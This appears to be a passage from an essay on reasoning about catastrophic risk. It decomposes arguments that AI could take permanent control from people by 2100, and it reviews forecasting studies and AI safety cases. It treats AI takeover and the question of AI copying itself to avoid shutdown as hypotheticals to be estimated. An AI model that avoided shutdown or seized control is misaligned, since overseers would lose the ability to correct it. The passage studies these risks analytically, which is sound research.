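An estimator could divide the possible flaws in a safety argument into kinds and ask what evidence would remain if the argument had each kind. If a physicist miscalculated how fast strange matter would destroy a star, the survival of the stars would still be some reason to think the collider safe. An error in the comparison between cosmic rays and the collider would remove much more of the evidence.

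A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can also add support. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would make dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to worry. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist.

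Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the three arguments has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Even if disaster then had a probability of 10%, the total risk from this source would be one in ten million, which is within the limit of 0.00000015. The 10% still has to be a guess, but it no longer has to be tiny. Like the pumps, however, the arguments may share a weakness. If there is a one in a thousand chance that all three rest on the same mistake about gravity, the risk is about one in ten thousand.

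Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might cause a disaster.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million makes the overall risk about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

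### How high is high enough?

The limit of 1,000 expected deaths was only an illustration, but anyone who uses a probability to make a decision needs some limit. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had argued for hours against launching because the cold might make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and lost two crews, about one flight in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. So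 two estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand, as forecasts of AI risk do, without both being worthless.

Price suggests, as a very crude limit, that the risk of AI destroying humanity should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about one in ten million. But he doesn't specify what corresponds to a flight. If it is a year, the risk adds up to about one in 100,000 over a century. If it is the whole development of AI, a one in ten million chance of eight billion deaths means 800 expected deaths, close to the limit that Ord and colleagues used.

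Nearly every published estimate is far above this limit of one in ten million. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times as high. Whether they or the AI experts are right hardly affects whether to take the risk seriously.

It matters more for deciding what to do, because each measure has its own threshold. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the probability p of a disaster that would do damage D. On average it prevents r × p × D of damage, so it is worth its cost if:

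p > C / (r × D)

Suppose the failure of the old dam would cause $500 million of damage. An inspection that costs $100,000 and would halve the risk is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 0.0004. Permanently draining the reservoir costs $50 million and eliminates the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.1. At the engineer's total of 0.065, the owners should inspect the dam but not drain the reservoir.

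Price considers the objection that AI risk has no objective probabilities. He answers that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people often have to decide from rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could justify stopping anything. He accepts that this is reasonable in general, but says the probabilities experts give for AI are very far from tiny.

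Price argues that people who dismiss AI risk need very strong evidence, and draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. A court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so unjust. Price treats AI risk like a possible heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the court, since they place the burden of proof on the other side and want strong evidence before a government restricts what people may do.

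Price argues against ignoring the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using it to justify restrictions on AI development. A government could accept both positions and pay for research, inspections and emergency plans, which cost little and restrict hardly anyone. The positions conflict over expensive measures such as halting development, particularly if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely. There would then be a risk of catastrophe with or without restrictions, and a low threshold for taking risks seriously would apply equally to both risks.

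## Making assumptions explicit

A threshold is only useful if people know what the probability they compare with it depends on. Most arguments about catastrophe reach the public as a sentence or two, with no list of premises, so anyone who wants to check one has to reconstruct it first. The errors described so far suggest an order for doing this:

1. Fix the conclusion. Decide what counts as the event, by what date, and how probable it must be for the argument to succeed.
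2. Write the shortest valid argument for that conclusion.
3. Suppose each premise false in turn, and drop it if the conclusion still follows.
4. Merge premises that stand or fall together.
5. Add the routes that reach the conclusion without one of the premises.
6. Estimate each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true.
7. Estimate the conclusion directly, and estimate the opposite outcome from its own premises.
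8. Reconcile the results.

It is best to write down a direct estimate of the catastrophe's probability before multiplying the probabilities of the premises, because people who have seen the product tend to keep their direct estimate close to it.

### An alarming argument

Serious people start from the argument that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones, and AI will be more intelligent than people, so it will displace them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which people who were worried about AI argued for eight weeks with people who were not. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

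Suppose an analyst puts this argument through the eight steps. All the analyst's numbers are invented and only show how the procedure works.

"Displace" could mean that people die out or that they lose control of their future. Humans share the planet with many less intelligent species, such as rats and crows. Their survival counts against the argument if the conclusion is extinction, but not if it is loss of control, because they have no say in what happens to the planet. The analyst takes the conclusion to be that by 2100 people will have permanently lost control of their future to AI systems. The speaker says that this "will" happen, so the analyst counts the argument as successful only if the probability is above one half.

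The first draft has six premises:

- People build AI that is far more capable than they are.
- AI systems reproduce and compete as a species does.
- They have goals of their own.
- Those goals conflict with people keeping control.
- People don't notice the danger in time.
- The systems take control permanently.

The second premise can be dropped, because a single AI system could take control even if AI systems never reproduced or competed like animals. People could notice the danger and still fail to stop it, so noticing matters only because it helps them stop the systems. The analyst therefore allows for it when estimating the last premise. The two premises about goals can be merged, because a system can't have conflicting goals without having goals. The estimate for the merged premise must reflect the doubts about both.

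| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, people build AI far more capable than they are in the ways that bring power | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with people keeping control | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| By 2100, those systems take control permanently | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The comparison with other species mainly supports the last row. Large mammals did not build humans, or train and test them before release, so their extinction is little evidence about whether AI's goals will conflict with people's, though it is better evidence about who would win such a conflict.

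People could also lose control without any conflict. They might hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they could no longer take them back. The analyst gives this a 0.05 chance if far more capable AI exists but doesn't take control in the way the table describes, and a 0.02 chance if such AI never arrives:

P(people lose control) = 0.16 + 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.20

### A reassuring argument

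One argument is that people have always adapted to new technology, so they will adapt to AI. The sceptics in the same project began from a similar idea, that the world usually changes slowly.

The analyst keeps the same event and date, so that the two arguments have opposite conclusions. This one concludes that people will still control their future in 2100. The analyst sets a higher threshold, 0.99, because someone who says this usually means that AI needs no special precautions.

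The shortest valid version of the argument adds the premise that people will do with AI whatever they have always done with new technology. This premise is stronger than necessary, because people might still adapt to AI even if some society once failed to adapt to a new weapon. The conclusion depends on whether AI shares the conditions that made adaptation possible in other cases. Cars, for example, killed people a few at a time, which left decades to introduce traffic laws and seat belts. The analyst therefore replaces the historical record with the premises that AI will give a clear warning before the harm becomes irreversible and that people will respond to the warning well enough and soon enough.

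The speaker has also left out a possibility that helps the argument. AI may never threaten human control, in which case people have nothing to adapt to. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.4. If AI does threaten human control, a clear warning has a probability of 0.7, and an adequate response has a probability of 0.6 if the warning comes. In the 58% of these cases without an adequate response, something else, such as rival AI systems blocking each other, has a 0.1 chance of averting the threat.

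P(people keep control) = 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.58 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

### Reconciling the two

The analyst now has 0.20 for losing control and 0.69 for keeping it. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.89.

The gap comes mainly from how likely each calculation makes dangerous systems. The first gives them a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the second gives 0.6, while both give people roughly even odds of keeping control once such systems exist. On reflection, the analyst sees that the 0.4 was an estimate for a single leading system, although the premise covers every such system that anyone builds before 2100, and that the 0.6 counted AI that is merely disruptive as a threat to control. Raising the 0.4 to 0.6 and lowering the 0.6 to 0.5 gives 0.27 for losing control and 0.74 for keeping it. These sum to 1.01, which is close enough to 1 for numbers this rough.

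Suppose the analyst's direct estimate of losing control, written down at the start, was 0.10. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, mention an experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity by two different methods tended to settle on something in between. A compromise here wouldn't show which estimate was wrong. It is more useful to ask what would have to change for 0.10 to be right. The second and third premises in the table would need a joint probability of about 0.07 instead of 0.30. If the analyst can think of a reason for the lower figure, that reason should be added to the argument. Otherwise the direct estimate should probably rise.

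On these numbers, neither argument reaches its threshold. For the alarming one to pass one half, its second and third premises would need a joint probability of about 0.6. The reassuring one is harder to fix, because even if the analyst were certain that no AI with conflicting goals would take control, the gradual handover would leave a risk of about 0.04, four times the threshold. Someone who wants to reassure the public therefore has to address that risk too.

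### When splitting a question helps

MacGregor and Armstrong tested whether people estimate a quantity better by estimating its parts and multiplying them. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated parts that the researchers chose. The table shows the average factor by which people were wrong on seven of the ten quantities, where 1 would be perfect.

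| Quantity | Correct answer | Error when estimated directly | Error when estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
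| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question helped with five of the six very large quantities and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as about twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a typical gain of about fourfold. On the smaller quantities, splitting typically made the error about one and a half times as large. The pattern remains, but it is weaker than they suggest, and only three of the five gains were statistically clear.

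Splitting a question into parts can go wrong, as the question about Argentine immigrants shows. People misjudged one part, the US population, by a factor of about two, and they disagreed about each part as much as they had about the whole.

In his 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, Donald MacGregor recommends splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and if six are, the product is about three times the correct value. He advises splitting the same question in several ways where possible and combining the results.

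These conditions hold for the reactor studies, whose overall probabilities are tiny and hard to judge but whose parts include pumps and valves with long records. They hold only partly for AI. The chance that people will build very capable systems by 2100 is probably easier to judge than the overall risk, but the chance that those systems could take control permanently may not be. Errors in the estimates are also likely to run in the same direction, since someone too hopeful about one premise is often too hopeful about the next.

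The experiments are indirect evidence at best, because participants estimated quantities that anyone could look up and didn't have to judge one event while supposing that several others had already happened. Splitting also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who split their estimates into parts expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 9% did. People who estimated directly expected 39% to, and 11% did.

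### What happens when opponents compare premises

Making assumptions explicit might still be worthwhile if it helped people who disagree move closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project tested this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes.

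The institute's larger 2022 tournament had ended in much the same way, although *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group in the 2023 project could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group began its account of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left this claim out when they described the worried group's position, although it determines which outcome someone treats as the default.

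The project did more to identify where the two groups disagreed than to reduce their disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, so they hardly disagreed about the first premise in the analyst's table. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

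The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a steep fall in population or well-being, their median probabilities were 40% and 30% respectively. The two groups' estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than 150 or hardly at all, depending on the conclusion and the date in the question.

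The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. One of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. Many of the questions that mattered most to one group mattered little to the other, so a single discovery is unlikely to settle the dispute.

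Researchers in other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's intuition was right, but people who disagree about what will happen by 2100 can't run that kind of study.

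### Conditional trees

A list of premises doesn't show which ones are most worth investigating. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed an interview method for finding this out in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world population below 5,000. Each person then named earlier events that would change this estimate, and said by how much. These events form a tree whose branches lead towards or away from extinction.

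The method rates an event by how much people expect to learn from it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise their estimate to 30%. By the law of total probability, their estimate must fall to 5% if the event doesn't happen. On average, the estimate will move by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. It would be far more shocking, but it is much less useful to watch for because it moves the estimate by an average of only 0.16 points. McCaslin and colleagues used a more technical measure, the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that would be removed by learning whether the event happens.

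They turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. One expert's worry that AI might take over administration became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do any of several specific things, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age adults from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions and 10 of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Answering the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectually, would remove about 6% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

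The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only eight raters, who made many of their forecasts very quickly. The ratings also measure how people *expect* to change their minds, which may differ from how they will react in 2030. The method was laborious, requiring more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

An easier way to find a disagreement is to start with someone else's decomposition. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an EA Forum essay, suggests filling in one's own probabilities and calculating the result, as Carlsmith's reviewers did. The essay adds that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one from nothing.

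### Recent lists of assumptions

After taking part in a public debate about AI doom, one EA Forum writer published an estimate that tried to leave no assumption unstated. It uses eleven claims from the debate's host, Liron Shapira, who holds that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. The writer gives most of the claims a probability:

| Claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
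| AGI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| People would stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can work out how to align a superintelligence | 20% |
| An unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity | 1% |

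If each figure assumes that the claims above it are false, the chance that all eight are false is about 18%.

The writer carries out some of the eight steps well. The writer removes the claim that AI will improve at a manageable pace because it repeats the claim about stopping AGI in time, and removes the claim that fear of AI doom rests on bad reasoning as true but mostly irrelevant. But two of the remaining rows overlap. The 50% chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe includes a 40% chance that it will be aligned by default. One way that could happen is for intelligence to bring moral goodness, which already has its own row. If the 40% includes that possibility, the row about moral goodness should be removed, which raises the total to about 26%.

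The writer assigns 80% to the remaining claim, that solving alignment will bring peace. This claim belongs to a separate route because it matters only if alignment succeeds. In discussing it, the writer says that rule by AI would be acceptable as long as it made people happy. A reader who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe would therefore need a different number, and couldn't have known this without that remark. The writer also admits that several of the probabilities are based on little more than a feeling, and stating them explicitly doesn't give them more support.

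In their failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability. They define three outcomes: every human is dead, civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or people have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. They describe how a failure could lead to each one. In one sequence, a dangerous process involving AI has serious effects, these spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails too. They insist that each step needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the others.

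Most informal arguments for extinction skip the last transitions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why this would not happen. Keeping the outcomes separate also weakens easy reassurance, because showing that some people would survive does not rule out the other two outcomes. A gradual loss of control need not begin with a disaster.

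They also reject a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every kind of danger, since people could do severe harm with an AI that has hardly any autonomy. They are similarly careful with their own idea of a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI can do and what people can control. They write it as a subtraction but add that nobody can calculate the result because neither quantity has an agreed scale. This caution leaves readers without probabilities, so they can't tell which transitions the two authors doubt most. Readers who find every transition plausible also can't tell whether they have overlooked how improbable the whole sequence is.

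### Doubts in a case for safety

AI developers are beginning to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Like arguments for doom, safety cases depend on many premises, and the doubts about those premises accumulate.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a case for the claim that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument is that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. They took a fragment with only seven components and asked how sure someone would have to be of each to be 95% sure of the fragment's conclusion. The answer was 99.3%, whether they added up the doubts or multiplied the probabilities:

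1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95 and 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

95% confidence in each of seven components gives a product of only 0.70. For the product to reach 0.95, a case with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that confident in claims about the future.

They caution that the result applies only to a case that needs every component and whose components are independent. A developer could support one claim with several different arguments, so that a flaw in one argument would not defeat the claim. A more modest conclusion would also help, because it is easier to be confident that the chance of damage above a certain amount is below a certain level than that there is no risk. A low product of probabilities doesn't show that a system is dangerous, since the system may be safe for reasons not included in the case.

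Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify but thought that producing them improved the case. They recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The nine-dot experiment supports this advice, since warning people that they were making a false assumption did not help them find it. Developers should then decide which doubts to tackle first based on how much each would lower overall confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified and how much effort it would take to resolve.

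Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the components with a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, but using language models as the experts. Other people can repeat such an estimate exactly, which they can't do with a human panel. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so a repeatable estimate could still be wrong.

A single probability also hides how much evidence lies behind it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, replace it with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, their usual formulas are:

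belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A system that passes eight tests out of eight gets a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. A system that passes 89 out of 98 gets 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between belief and disbelief gives both systems a probability of 0.9, but a few more tests could change the first system's probability a great deal and would barely affect the second's.

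The method also makes some unstated premises hard to overlook. For every step from a premise to a conclusion, the analyst has to say how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and if the premise is false. If a claim depends on an assumption, such as that the system has no internet access, the analyst writes the claim as "safe, given no internet access" and either carries the condition through to the final conclusion or removes it once, using the law of total probability. Removing the condition only once prevents double counting. Suppose two sub-claims are both certain if the assumption holds and both false otherwise, and the assumption has a probability of 0.9. The probability that both are true is 0.9, but an analyst who allowed for the same doubt in each sub-claim and then multiplied would get 0.81.

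### Where a list has to stop

Nobody can write down every premise. The premise that AI gives a clear warning assumes that somebody is watching for one, that others believe them, and that the warning is not a false alarm, and each of these rests on further assumptions. It is sensible to stop when the remaining premises are nearly certain or wouldn't affect the decision, but many small doubts can add up. If an argument omits fifty assumptions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is false. That chance is far too large to ignore in a claim that the risk is below 1%, but it makes little difference to a claim that the risk is above 10%.

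A list of assumptions can also omit evidence that a person has but can't express. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of dams may distrust one before she can say why, and a calculation that uses only her stated reasons will omit that distrust. The Forecasting Research Institute considers whether its two groups kept disagreeing because of worldviews that are hard to put into words. MacGregor and Armstrong advise using people's direct estimates of a quantity when those vary less than their estimates of its parts.

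The engineer's unease deserves weight partly because she has since learned which dams leaked. Nobody has had such feedback about superintelligence, so unexplained confidence in either disaster or people's ability to cope deserves less weight, although it may still reflect something real. Forecasters can make that confidence visible by publishing their direct estimate of the overall probability next to the product of their probabilities for each premise. Kokotajlo did this when he reviewed Carlsmith's argument, so readers can see that his direct estimate is higher and ask him why.
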